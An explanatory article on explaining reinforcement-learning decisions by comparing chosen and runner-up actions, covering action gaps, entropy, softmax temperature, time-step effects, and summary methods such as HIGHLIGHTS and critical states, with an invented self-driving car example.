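# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies by their alternative actions: second-best options, margins and the stability of decisions

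## Policies, action values and the question "why not the other action?"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers have used it to play video games, control robots and drive cars. The agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which it makes the next. Most current agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's many numbers why the agent did one thing and not another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover those reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they aim to explain: an agent's behaviour as a whole, a particular stretch of it, or one action in one situation. Explanations by alternative actions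 mostly deal with single actions, comparing what the agent did with something else it could have done.

### States, rewards and action values

At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. For a driving agent, the state might include its own speed and the positions of nearby cars, and the reward might be a small positive number for each metre of progress and a large negative one for a collision. The designers choose the reward, and the agent learns to maximise only that. If they forget to include a penalty for abrupt lane changes, making one does not lower the agent's reward.

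The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, and later rewards get more weight as γ approaches 1.

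A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and the agent draws one. Given a policy, every action in every state has a Q-value, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy from then on. For example, if a car moves to the left lane and the policy would steer it back two seconds later, the Q-value of moving left includes the return trip, so it differs from the value of staying in the left lane.

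In an invented example, a self-driving car on a motorway has three actions, with Q-values of 10.0 for keeping its lane, 9.8 for moving left and 4.0 for braking. The agent is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it keeps its lane. Moving left is the runner-up, 0.2 behind, and braking trails by 6.0.

### Agents that compare values and agents that do not

The driving agent needs to get its Q-values from somewhere. In Q-learning, an algorithm that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent starts with arbitrary guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

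Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward that followed, s′ the new state and α a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose an agent in a maze values a right turn at 5. It turns right, receives no reward, and arrives in a cell where its best action has a value of 8. With γ = 0.9, the new experience gives the right turn a value of 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and with α = 0.5 the agent moves its estimate halfway there, to 6.1. After enough such corrections the estimates can come close to the true values, but each is still an estimate that depends on other estimates.

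A table of Q-values is impractical when the states are camera images, because the agent will hardly ever see the same image twice. The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the values. The agent still chooses the action with the largest value, as it would with a table. In 2015 Google DeepMind reported that a DQN agent played 49 Atari games at a level comparable to that of a professional games tester.

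The one exception is during training, when the agent usually takes a random action every so often to find out whether its low estimates are wrong. The Q-values play no part in choosing that action, so an explanation that cited them would be false. The invented car never explores in this way.

Other agents have a separate policy network, which produces the action directly. Training adjusts the weights of this network in whatever direction raises the expected return. For a short list of actions the network typically computes a preference h for each one and turns the preferences into probabilities:

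π(a | s) = exp h(s, a) / Σ exp h(s, b)

with the sum running over all the actions b. These preferences look like Q-values and are something else. A Q-value forecasts a return, so with good training it settles near a definite figure. A preference forecasts nothing. If one action is better than the rest, even slightly, training can go on pushing its preference up without limit. A policy network could therefore put nearly all its probability on keeping the lane in a state where moving left would have earned almost the same return.

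Many of these agents also learn values. In actor-critic methods, a second network, the critic, estimates returns, which are used in training to measure whether the policy network, the actor, did better or worse than expected. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) works this way, as does PPO (proximal policy optimisation) in its usual form. But in both, the critic estimates one value for the whole state, not one for each action, and the agent does not use it to choose actions. The second most probable action can still be identified, but estimating its value takes extra work. If the action is a steering angle, which can take any value in a range, the network may produce only an average angle and a spread around it, in which case "the second-best action" has no obvious meaning.

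So "it kept its lane because that scored 10.0 and moving left scored 9.8" literally describes how the greedy agent with Q-values chose. The same sentence about a PPO agent would be an outside assessment of the choice, because a PPO agent doesn't choose by comparing action values.

### Why people ask "why this rather than that?"

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. Its first finding is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they don't mention Q. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. For an agent's decision, the fact is the action taken and the foil is an action not taken. A passenger who asks why a car stayed in its lane wants to know why it didn't do something else, such as change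 lanes, rather than how it was trained.

The same fact can need different explanations for different foils. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door, and somebody explains that she was hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for doing either. Similarly, "slowing down would have caused a delay" may explain why the car kept its lane rather than brake. The passenger needs another answer for why it didn't move left, because that would not have slowed it down either.

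Lipton made the requirement precise by stating that an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Contrastive explanations are therefore easier to give than complete ones. Miller gives the example of a program that classifies arthropods. If it labels a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", citing the six legs is enough, even though having six legs does not by itself make something a beetle. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes a similar practical case, arguing that it is simpler to explain one event than everything a model does.

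Some philosophers think that the point is overstated. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that people who are merely curious ask plain questions with no foil, which call for an unbroken causal chain, and that contrastive questions arise when something unexpected happens. Ruben doubts that causal explanations are inevitably contrastive, and argues that traditional theories could account for them even if they were. This dispute makes little difference to the passenger's question. If she asks because the car surprised her, she expected it to do something else, and that other action is her foil on either view.

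Contrastive explanations are easily confused with counterfactual ones. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a counterfactual explanation, in the usual sense, as an account of how the input would have to change for the system to decide differently. A rejected loan applicant, for example, learns what to change in the application. For the car, a counterfactual explanation describes what other traffic would have made it move left, whereas a contrastive explanation compares two actions in the same traffic.

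### Which foil, when the user names none

If the passenger asks "why didn't you brake?", she has named her foil, and the answer should be about braking. Often she will only ask "why did you stay in this lane?", which names no foil. Lipton showed that taking the foil to be simply not-P (here, not staying in the lane) amounts to asking for all the causes of P, which the contrast was meant to avoid.

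Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) deals with agents that programmers build from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its method combines the explanations for all valid foils, including every factor that appears in at least one of them. This is manageable with three actions, but with dozens the answer will tend to grow back towards the complete explanation, which is more than the user wanted.

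Another approach starts from the user. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) defines the foil as the action the user expected. This action can differ between users and situations, and identifying it is the main challenge. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) addresses this challenge with a model of people, a classifier trained to predict which exercise a non-expert would pick in a task where someone recommends physical exercises. When the system's own suggestion was right, the foil was the exercise that the classifier scored highest, excluding that suggestion. This foil is a kind of runner-up, but the ranking comes from the model of people, not from the system being explained.

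The simplest choice of foil is the action the agent ranked second. Identifying it requires no model of the passenger, only the scores the agent used to make its decision, and the agent would have taken this action if its first choice had been unavailable. Psychology gives this choice some support. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) observes that people are more likely to ask "Why crow rather than magpie?" than "Why crow rather than emu?", so a foil should presumably be something that could easily have been the case instead.

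This support is weaker than it looks. Moving left and keeping the lane have similar expected returns, which is a different kind of similarity from that between a crow and a magpie. Two actions can have the same expected return but little else in common. For example, a car may swerve left or right round a fallen branch with equal Q-values and end up on opposite sides of the road. Lipton also required fact and foil to have a largely similar history, but all the actions available in a state share the same history, so this requirement doesn't favour moving left over braking. A passenger who has just noticed a lorry ahead is wondering about braking, wherever it ranks. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) rules out any single strategy for unstated foils, because different applications need different strategies. The runner-up is best treated as a default, to be dropped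 as soon as there is evidence of what the person had in mind.

### What "moving left nearly won" tells a passenger

Suppose the passenger gets the default answer, that the car kept its lane and moving left was a close second. This means the car estimated that moving left at that moment, and then driving as it normally does, would be almost as good as staying in its lane. If she had assumed that the car treated the left lane as dangerous, she can probably drop that idea, because a serious risk of collision should have lowered the score for moving left well below 9.8, provided that the designers penalised collisions heavily and the estimate is sound.

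"Nearly" describes only how close the scores are. Because the agent is greedy, it would keep its lane every time in exactly the same state with the same network. "Almost as good" also means almost as good by the reward that the designers wrote down, which may leave out things the passenger cares about, such as motion sickness.

She also has not heard a reason yet. Miller reports that people find statistics unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause comes with them. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about the same. "10.0 against 9.8" has much the same defect. It identifies the foil and how much lower its value was, but leaves out the difference between the two cases that Lipton's condition requires.

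The passenger could still reasonably ask whether the choice was fragile, so that a little sensor noise or another day of training would have made moving left the top-ranked action. The passenger could also ask whether the choice mattered, since the estimated values of keeping the lane and moving left differ by only 0.2, while those of keeping the lane and braking differ by 6.0. A third question is what about the traffic, the reward or the training made keeping the lane worth the extra 0.2.

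## Ways to measure how far the chosen action leads

The driving agent's choice to keep its lane (10.0) leads moving left (9.8) by 0.2 and braking (4.0) by 6.0, so it looks close or clear depending on the comparison. Researchers have built measures on both comparisons and on several others, and often call the result the "importance" or "criticality" of the state. Readers told that a decision had a wide margin therefore need to know which measure was used.

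### Margins in Q-values

The action gap is the best Q-value in a state minus the second best, which for the car is 10.0 − 9.8 = 0.2. It is the expected return the agent would lose by taking the second-best action once. If the gap is overestimated by more than 0.2, the second-best action is actually the better one. If the network's estimates are typically off by a few tenths, the state is a near tie.

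The action gap measures what the agent loses by taking the other action once and then going back to its policy. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that can eat cake again and again. Each helping brings a reward of 1 and a 50% chance of ending up permanently in a bad state. Eating once and abstaining ever after lowers the agent's expected return by a small amount, ε, which is the action gap between abstaining and eating. An agent that always eats loses ε / (1 − γ/2), or about 1.8ε with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Similarly, the car's 0.2 is what it loses by moving left once, and it could lose much more if it moved left habitually.

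For the car, the best value minus the worst is 10.0 − 4.0 = 6.0, which is how much the agent could lose by choosing the worst available action. *From Actions to Words* (2025) explains that HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects moments of an agent's behaviour to show to people, originally scored states this way. Huber and colleagues later replaced the worst action with the second best, according to *I Don't Think So* (2021). The car's state would rank high under the original rule and low under the revised one.

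Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) object to best minus worst for a similar reason in *Know your Trajectory*. They consider a state less critical when it has several good actions than when one is clearly superior, but best minus worst can be equally large in both cases. Whether this is a defect depends on what someone wants to know. An engineer who worries that the car might brake for no reason in fast traffic needs the best-minus-worst gap of 6.0, even though two of the three actions are fine. A passenger who wonders why the car didn't move left needs the 0.2 gap between the best two actions.

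A third measure compares the best action with the average. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting at random in it would be much worse than acting optimally. They subtract the mean Q-value of all the actions from the highest and check whether the difference exceeds a threshold. The car's mean is 7.93, so the difference is about 2.07. The difference should be small on an empty motorway, where small changes of speed or direction hardly matter, and large when the vehicle in front brakes hard and most actions lead to a crash.

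All three measures depend on which actions the designers put on the list. Adding a terrible option can inflate the measures that use the whole list. If the designers add a reverse gear with a Q-value of −50, best minus worst jumps from 6.0 to 60 and best minus mean from 2.07 to about 16.6, while the action gap stays at 0.2. Adding a trivial variant of the chosen action can make the action gap meaningless. If the designers instead add a near-copy of keeping the lane, with a slightly different steering command and a Q-value of 9.99, the action gap drops to 0.01, while best minus worst stays at 6.0 and best minus mean falls only to about 1.55.

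### From values to probabilities

A stochastic policy offers other measures. The probability margin is the probability of the most likely action minus that of the next. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over all the actions:

H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

The policy's entropy is 0 when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. With three actions, the maximum is log 3, or about 1.10 in natural logarithms. Huang and colleagues use low entropy as a second definition of a critical state. Entropy measures how concentrated the policy's probabilities are overall but doesn't identify any alternative action, while the probability margin measures how much more often the agent would pick its most likely action than the runner-up.

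For the greedy car these measures are useless, because keeping the lane has probability 1 and the entropy is 0, as in every other state. A softmax policy, also known as a Boltzmann policy, gives graded probabilities. It uses the formula by which policy networks turn preferences into probabilities, with Q-values divided by a number τ in place of the preferences:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

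Here τ is the temperature, which is positive and controls how random the policy is. Dividing the probability of the best action a₁ by that of the runner-up a₂ cancels the sum, which leaves

π(a₁ | s) / π(a₂ | s) = exp((Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂))/τ)

and taking logarithms gives

log [π(a₁ | s) / π(a₂ | s)] = action gap / τ

So for a softmax policy, the action gap and the ratio of the top two probabilities carry the same information, provided that the temperature is known. For the car, two temperatures give these results:

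| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of keeping the lane | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Probability of moving left | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Probability of braking | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| Probability margin | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Log of the ratio of the top two | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Entropy | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Action gap | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A passenger who saw probabilities of 98% and 2% would conclude that moving left was never a serious option, while at 55% and 45% the two actions would seem almost equally good. The estimated returns are the same in both cases. Anyone who knows the temperature can recover the difference between those returns by multiplying the log ratio of the probabilities by the temperature, which gives 4.0 × 0.05 = 0.2 in the first case.

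Clifford and colleagues correct best minus worst by multiplying it by a confidence score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum. At temperature 1, the car's confidence score is about 0.37, which reduces the importance from 6.0 to 2.2. At temperature 0.05, the score is 0.92 and the importance is 5.5, so a low temperature largely removes the correction for near-equal actions. Another version avoids probabilities by measuring how many standard deviations the chosen Q-value is above the mean, which is about 0.74 for the car.

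They tested the variants on a simulated lunar lander, using each to rank runs recorded throughout an agent's training. The top five runs had an average reward of 117 when ranked by best minus worst alone, 121 with the entropy correction and 188 with the standardised Q-value. A fourth variant, which weighted each state by how close its value was to that of the goal, averaged 207. But the test measured how well each score picked out successful runs, and a score can do that well while being a poor guide to how close a single decision was.

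### Why many policies look certain everywhere

The softmax link holds only if the policy is a softmax of the Q-values, which ordinary training does not encourage. The expected return of a stochastic choice is the average of the Q-values, weighted by the probabilities, so any probability on a lesser action lowers it. At temperature 1, the car's mixture is worth about 9.90, while always keeping the lane is worth 10.0. Training for return alone therefore pushes the policy towards certainty even in a near tie. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) note in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that when the agent can observe the full state, the policy with the highest expected return is deterministic. *Soft Q Network* (2019) points out that if two actions are exactly equal in value, the policy may settle on one of them at random, since both give the same return.

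Huang and colleagues observe that ordinary training can produce essentially deterministic policies, "treating all states as critical". Such a policy could give keeping the lane a near-certain probability in an emergency, but also when another action is nearly or exactly as good. The probability alone can't distinguish these cases, which is a serious loss of information for an explanation.

Maximum-entropy training changes the agent's objective by adding the policy's entropy, multiplied by the temperature, to the reward at every step. This rewards the agent for spreading probability across actions. If the Q-values in the car's state stay fixed and the temperature is 1, always keeping the lane scores 10.0 for return and 0 for entropy, or 10.0 in total. Choosing among the three actions with equal probability scores 7.93 plus 1.10, or 9.03. The softmax mixture scores 9.90 plus 0.70, or 10.60,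 and no other mixture does better.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, prove this by rewriting the combined score as a constant minus the temperature times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the softmax policy. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the score is highest when the policy equals the softmax policy. Their full version penalises departures from an arbitrary reference policy, and the formula above is the case where that reference policy gives all actions equal probability.

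A policy trained this way spreads its probability across actions that are about equally good and concentrates it where one action is much better. The best-known algorithm for this is soft actor-critic, or SAC, which trains a policy network to approximate the softmax of its Q-values. Haarnoja and colleagues designed it for continuous actions, and *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (2019) adapts it to short lists of actions like the car's. Designers set the temperature by hand in the first version, but a later version adjusts it automatically to keep entropy above a lower bound, as *SACn* (2025) explains. Haarnoja and colleagues apply the bound to the average entropy across states because they want the policy to stay random where the best action is uncertain and become nearly deterministic where good actions are clearly distinct from bad ones.

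These probabilities still need to be interpreted with care. SAC uses "soft" Q-values, which include expected future entropy bonuses, so a gap between two of them partly reflects a difference in how random the policy will be later. The policy network is also only an approximation. Huang and colleagues trained their policies with SAC and found that Q-values identified critical states more reliably than entropy did, because a policy can gain entropy by exploiting quirks of its environment. For example, if the environment clips steering commands at a limit, a policy can spread its commands far past that limit and collect the entropy bonus while the wheels turn by the same amount every time.

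### What makes gaps hard to compare

An action gap of 0.2 has no meaning on its own, because its size depends on choices unrelated to the traffic, such as the scale of the reward. If the designers multiply every reward by 100, the car's gap becomes 20, but a greedy car drives the same way. A softmax policy changes unless its temperature grows by the same factor. Multiplying the rewards by 20 at temperature 1 has the same effect on its probabilities as lowering the temperature to 0.05. For this reason, *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) omits the temperature from its formulas and treats it as part of the reward scale.

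Dividing the gap by the best Q-value gives the relative action gap, which does not depend on the scale of the rewards. For the car, it is 0.2 / 10.0, or 2%. However, adding a constant to every reward changes it. If the designers add 10 to the reward at every step of an endless drive, with γ = 0.9, every Q-value rises by 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. The relative gap falls to 0.2 / 110.0, or about 0.18%, although the car still makes the same choices.

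The discount factor can change the ranking of actions as well as the gap between them. Suppose an action in a game loses 1 point now and gains 3 points ten steps later, while the alternative gains nothing. The first action leads by 1.71 with γ = 0.99 and by only 0.05 with γ = 0.9, and it trails by 0.68 with γ = 0.8. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the real objective is often an undiscounted total, such as the final score in a game, and that designers discount mainly to make learning easier. In one of their small tasks, a high discount factor gave the best undiscounted score. In another, which had a 12-step limit, a low discount factor gave the best score, because the agent with a high one went for a large reward first and ran out of time to collect both. A discounted gap can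 therefore misstate how much an action matters to the people who judge the agent.

The differences between Q-values also depend on the length of a time step. An agent that decides ten times a second can start correcting a poor choice a tenth of a second later. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that for short steps these differences shrink in proportion to the step. The Q-value of an action is the reward collected during the step plus the discounted value of the next state. A shorter step leaves less time to collect reward, and the next state is closer to the present one whatever the agent does. As the step length approaches zero, all actions in a state therefore approach the same value.

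If the car's numbers came from one decision per second, at ten decisions per second the action gap would be roughly 0.02, and braking would trail the chosen action by roughly 0.6 rather than 6.0. A softmax policy with its temperature still at 1 would brake with probability 0.22 at each decision, up from 0.001. Bellemare and colleagues used a simulated bicycle that requires a decision every hundredth of a second. Reaching the goal typically takes at least 50,000 decisions, so no single one contributes much.

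Tallec and colleagues build on a correction that Leemon Baird proposed in the 1990s. They take the advantage of an action, which is its Q-value minus the value of following the policy from that state, and divide it by the length of the step. For the greedy car, the advantage of moving left is 9.8 − 10.0 = −0.2, which gives −0.2 per second with one decision a second and about the same with ten. The discount factor also has to change with the length of the step. A factor of 0.9 per second becomes 0.9^0.1 ≈ 0.99 per tenth of a second. If the designers left it at 0.9, the agent would look ahead about one second instead of ten.

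The later paper *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) compares the whole distribution of returns for each action. Suppose one action always returns 10 and another returns 0 or 20 with equal probability. Their averages are the same, so the action gap is 0, but the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, is 10. In some random environments this distance shrinks only with the square root of the time step. A step 100 times shorter then makes the distance about 10 times smaller, but the gap between averages about 100 times smaller. The passenger might care about the difference even at an ordinary time step, since two actions with close Q-values can be a safe option and a gamble. Wiltzer and colleagues also use "action gap" for the smallest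 difference between any two actions, which need not involve the best one. For the car's three actions, this is also 0.2.

### Uneven gaps within one agent

Even with the same reward, discount factor and time step, gaps in different states may not be comparable. Van Seijen and colleagues found this while studying why agents with low discount factors learn badly. They used a row of 50 states with a reward at each end, where moving left is always the best choice. The agent could represent the correct values exactly, but in most versions neighbouring states shared some weights, so updating one state's value also changed its neighbours' values. In those versions, performance collapsed when the discount factor fell below a certain point. When each state had its own weight, the agent did well with any discount factor.

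Poor performance at low discount factors was usually blamed on small action gaps, since lowering the discount factor shrinks them. Van Seijen and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times larger, but performance barely changed. They then added 100 to every Q-value, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values, and performance again changed little. They concluded that the problem was how much the gaps differed between states, which they measured as the standard deviation of the gap's base-10 logarithm, excluding states where the gap is zero.

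The action gap can differ greatly between states even when the decision is equally clear-cut. Suppose that, in a simplified row, moves always succeed and only the left end brings a reward, of 1. A move in the wrong direction then adds two steps wherever the agent is. With γ = 0.9, the action gap is 0.19 next to the reward and about 0.003 forty steps further away. With γ = 0.5, the first gap is around a trillion times larger than the second. Van Seijen and colleagues evened out the gaps by having the agent learn a logarithm of the values, which allowed much lower discount factors to work. In the simplified row with γ = 0.9, the difference between the logarithms of the two Q-values is 0.21 in almost every state.

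Their experiments were about learning, but they are also evidence against using a single cut-off to decide which gaps are small. A threshold of 0.01 would label nearly half of the states in the simplified row as near ties just because they are far from the reward. Whether a gap is small depends on how large the errors are in that state, and an explanation that reports only the gap leaves this out.

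### When there is no second action

The action gap doesn't work for a continuous action such as a steering angle, because there is no second-best action. If the best angle is 0°, an angle of 0.001° is almost exactly as good, and there is always a closer one. Suppose the Q-value falls by half the square of the angle in degrees, and the designers allow angles from −3° to 3° in steps of 1°. The action gap is then 0.5. With steps of 0.1° it is 0.005, so it mostly reflects the step size. The difference between the best and mean Q-values changes much less, from 2.0 with the coarse steps to 1.55 with the fine ones, and it approaches 1.5 as the steps shrink further.

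Huang and colleagues divide continuous actions into discrete ones, then compute the best action's value minus the mean. If an agent has learned only the values of states, they suggest simulating each action for one step and using the value of the state it leads to. The width of the range of actions still affects the result, because extreme steering angles lower the mean.

Their other option, entropy, doesn't require dividing the actions into steps. SAC commonly draws continuous actions from a bell curve. For a single action, such as a steering angle, the curve's entropy depends only on its width. A standard deviation of 2° gives an entropy of 2.11 and one of 0.5° gives 0.73, so the angle varies less in the second case. The entropy of continuous actions can be negative, and it depends on the unit, so expressing the same angles in radians lowers both figures by about 4. In their benchmark tests,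 Haarnoja and colleagues had SAC take the average action rather than draw one at random. When an agent runs this way, its steering doesn't vary at random, and the width of the curve shows how much variation training left room for.

Neither measure supplies a foil. A passenger who asks what else the car might have done won't learn much from "steering 0.1° further left" or from an entropy value. One solution is to look for the best action that differs from the chosen one by at least a minimum amount, which the designers must pick. Another is to look for separate peaks in the Q-values, such as passing a fallen branch on the left and passing it on the right. A single bell curve cannot represent two such peaks, and one wide enough to cover both would have its centre on the branch. Haarnoja and colleagues mention more flexible policies, built with normalising flows, that can represent several peaks,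 in which case the runner-up would be the second peak.

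## Using margins to choose which decisions to show people

The passenger asked about a single lane choice, but someone deciding whether to buy the car wants to know how it drives in general. At one decision per second, an hour's drive contains 3,600 decisions, most of which hardly matter. Researchers have used margins to choose the few worth showing people.

### HIGHLIGHTS

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm scores each state by its best Q-value minus its worst, and uses these scores to reduce many hours of an agent's behaviour to a few short clips. Amir and Amir (2018) compare the clips to the videos that sports scouts make of players, but they want the clips to include failures as well as successes.

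The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and scores every state the agent reaches. It keeps a list of the highest-scoring states, five in the experiments. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one only if its own score is higher. The car's lane choice, with a score of 6.0, would replace a state that scored 5.2. Because a single frame means little to a viewer, the algorithm saves a clip of 40 states around each chosen one, including the ten that follow it. It then skips 50 states before considering another, so that the clips don't overlap. The summary is the five clips on the list after 50 simulated games.

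The five highest scores may come from five nearly identical moments. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already on the list, and replaces that state if the new one scores higher. For example, a second near-collision with a lorry can replace only the first near-collision, so a lower-scoring motorway exit stays on the list.

Amir and Amir tested the clips on people, using three agents that played a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. In the first experiment, 40 participants watched clips of two agents at a time, with the points hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. Every participant compared agents using HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips of random moments and clips from the start of play.

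Participants' odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, enough to raise a 50% chance of a correct choice to about 70%. They were 12 times as high as with the opening clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when participants compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. The opening clips misled people most in what should have been the easiest comparison, possibly because the best agent took more risks early in the game.

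A second experiment, with 48 participants, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The basic version again beat random clips, this time in every comparison, with an odds ratio of 3.1. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had an odds ratio of 5.2 against random clips, but it was significantly better than the basic version only when participants compared the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart. Participants who got that comparison right with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent.

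Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who watch a short summary don't know what it left out. Picking the better player is also a limited test of understanding, because it doesn't require anyone to predict what an agent will do next. Since the clips show only the action taken, viewers have to work out what the bad alternative was.

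### Critical states and taking control

Saulières counts eight works that select critical states, using various definitions. Huang and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to use a robot and when to take over from it. They call a state critical if the best Q-value is far above the average, or if the policy's entropy is low. Before using the robot, a person sees how it acts in such states. If those actions look right, she can let the robot act on its own in similar situations. If she meets a situation that seems critical to her but resembles none of the examples, she should take control.

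Their first study used the video game Pong to test how people react to errors in such a set of examples. The researchers divided 72 participants into six groups. Five groups each saw a small set of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand. One set was correct, one contained a wrong action, one lacked a critical state, and two included a state that wasn't really critical. The sixth group learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. Participants then rated the policy and said whether they would take control in six situations, two of them critical.

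Seeing a wrong action made people trust the policy less, want to deploy it less and think it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). A missing or superfluous critical state didn't significantly change any of these ratings. People who saw sets with these errors tended to take control a little more often in the critical situations, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who saw the correct set still took control in a critical situation, although they had seen the policy handle a similar one correctly.

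In the second study, Huang and colleagues trained two real policies to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. One was trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 time steps. The other was trained for only 3,000 iterations and crashed about once every 640 time steps, but it failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. To choose examples, they recorded 10,000 time steps of each policy, took the most critical 10%, grouped these into ten clusters of similar states and used the most critical state in each cluster. The clustering has the same purpose as the diversity rule in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

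The 60 participants saw both policies through critical states, random states or a one-minute drive. Those who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The difference was not significant in the other two groups. Trust ratings were also higher for the better policy, though not significantly. This is a good result for the method, since crash rates alone would barely have distinguished the two policies.

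But people who saw critical states were also less inclined than people in the other groups to take over from either policy. The worse policy could not handle two of the test situations, so some of this extra trust was probably misplaced.

### Scoring whole runs

A moment can be hard to judge without seeing the manoeuvre it belongs to, so Clifford and colleagues score an entire run by averaging the scores of its states. Their preferred score weights best minus worst by closeness to the goal. In the lunar-lander test, the five runs ranked highest by this score lasted 319 steps on average, while the five ranked highest by best minus worst alone all reached the 1,000-step limit.

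They also checked whether the top-ranked run was hard to improve on. For each step of the run, they created an altered run by forcing the agent to take a different action at that step and then letting it follow its policy again. In Acrobot, a task in which the agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible, every altered run took longer than the original. When they used best minus worst to choose the original run, some of the altered runs were shorter.

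This approach favours successes, which is a drawback for a prospective buyer. Averaging can also hide an emergency. If 99 states in a drive score 1 and one scores 50, the average is 1.49, so the drive ranks below an uneventful one in which every state scores 2. Clifford and colleagues did not test whether their selections help people. They also found the method less useful for fully trained agents, whose runs are nearly all equally good, and they suggest going back to selecting a few critical states within a run.

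### Dangers missing from the agent's scores

All of these methods rely on the agent's own value estimates, which can be wrong in the situations that people most need to see. Suppose the car comes upon a ladder in its lane. It never encountered one in training, and its network estimates 10.0 for keeping the lane, 9.8 for moving left and 9.5 for braking. Hitting the ladder would actually wreck the car, so the true value of keeping the lane is −40. With correct values, the gap between the best and worst actions would be 49.8, and HIGHLIGHTS would probably include the moment in its summary. With the network's estimates, the gap is only 0.5, so HIGHLIGHTS leaves the moment out, and the prospective buyer sees the car competently handling only the dangers it has learned about.

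Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to recognise states that people consider important. Their participants found HIGHLIGHTS clips significantly more helpful than the alternatives only for the best of the three agents. Inaccurate Q-values in the weaker agents may explain this, but those agents also had fewer skills to show.

Huang and colleagues rely on viewers to notice what is missing, and concede that this is a considerable burden. Even in their Pong study, where the correct set had only two critical states, removing one didn't significantly change people's ratings, although its absence implied that the policy would miss balls coming from above. It would be much harder to notice that none of ten motorway scenes includes a ladder.

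### Measuring the cost of mistakes

One way to check the agent's scores is to simulate what would happen if it made mistakes. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the true criticality of a moment as the discounted reward that the agent would lose, on average, by taking n random actions in a row before returning to its policy:

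c(t, n) = E[return under the policy] − E[return with n random actions from time t]

For the car's original lane choice and n = 1, this equals best minus mean, or 2.07, if the Q-values are correct. The simulation measures the rewards directly, so it doesn't need correct Q-values. It also doesn't use the action that the agent ranks worst, which may not be a bad action. An earlier short paper by the same team, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives the reason for not relying on the agent's own estimates, which is that a policy is "potentially unaware of its own failings".

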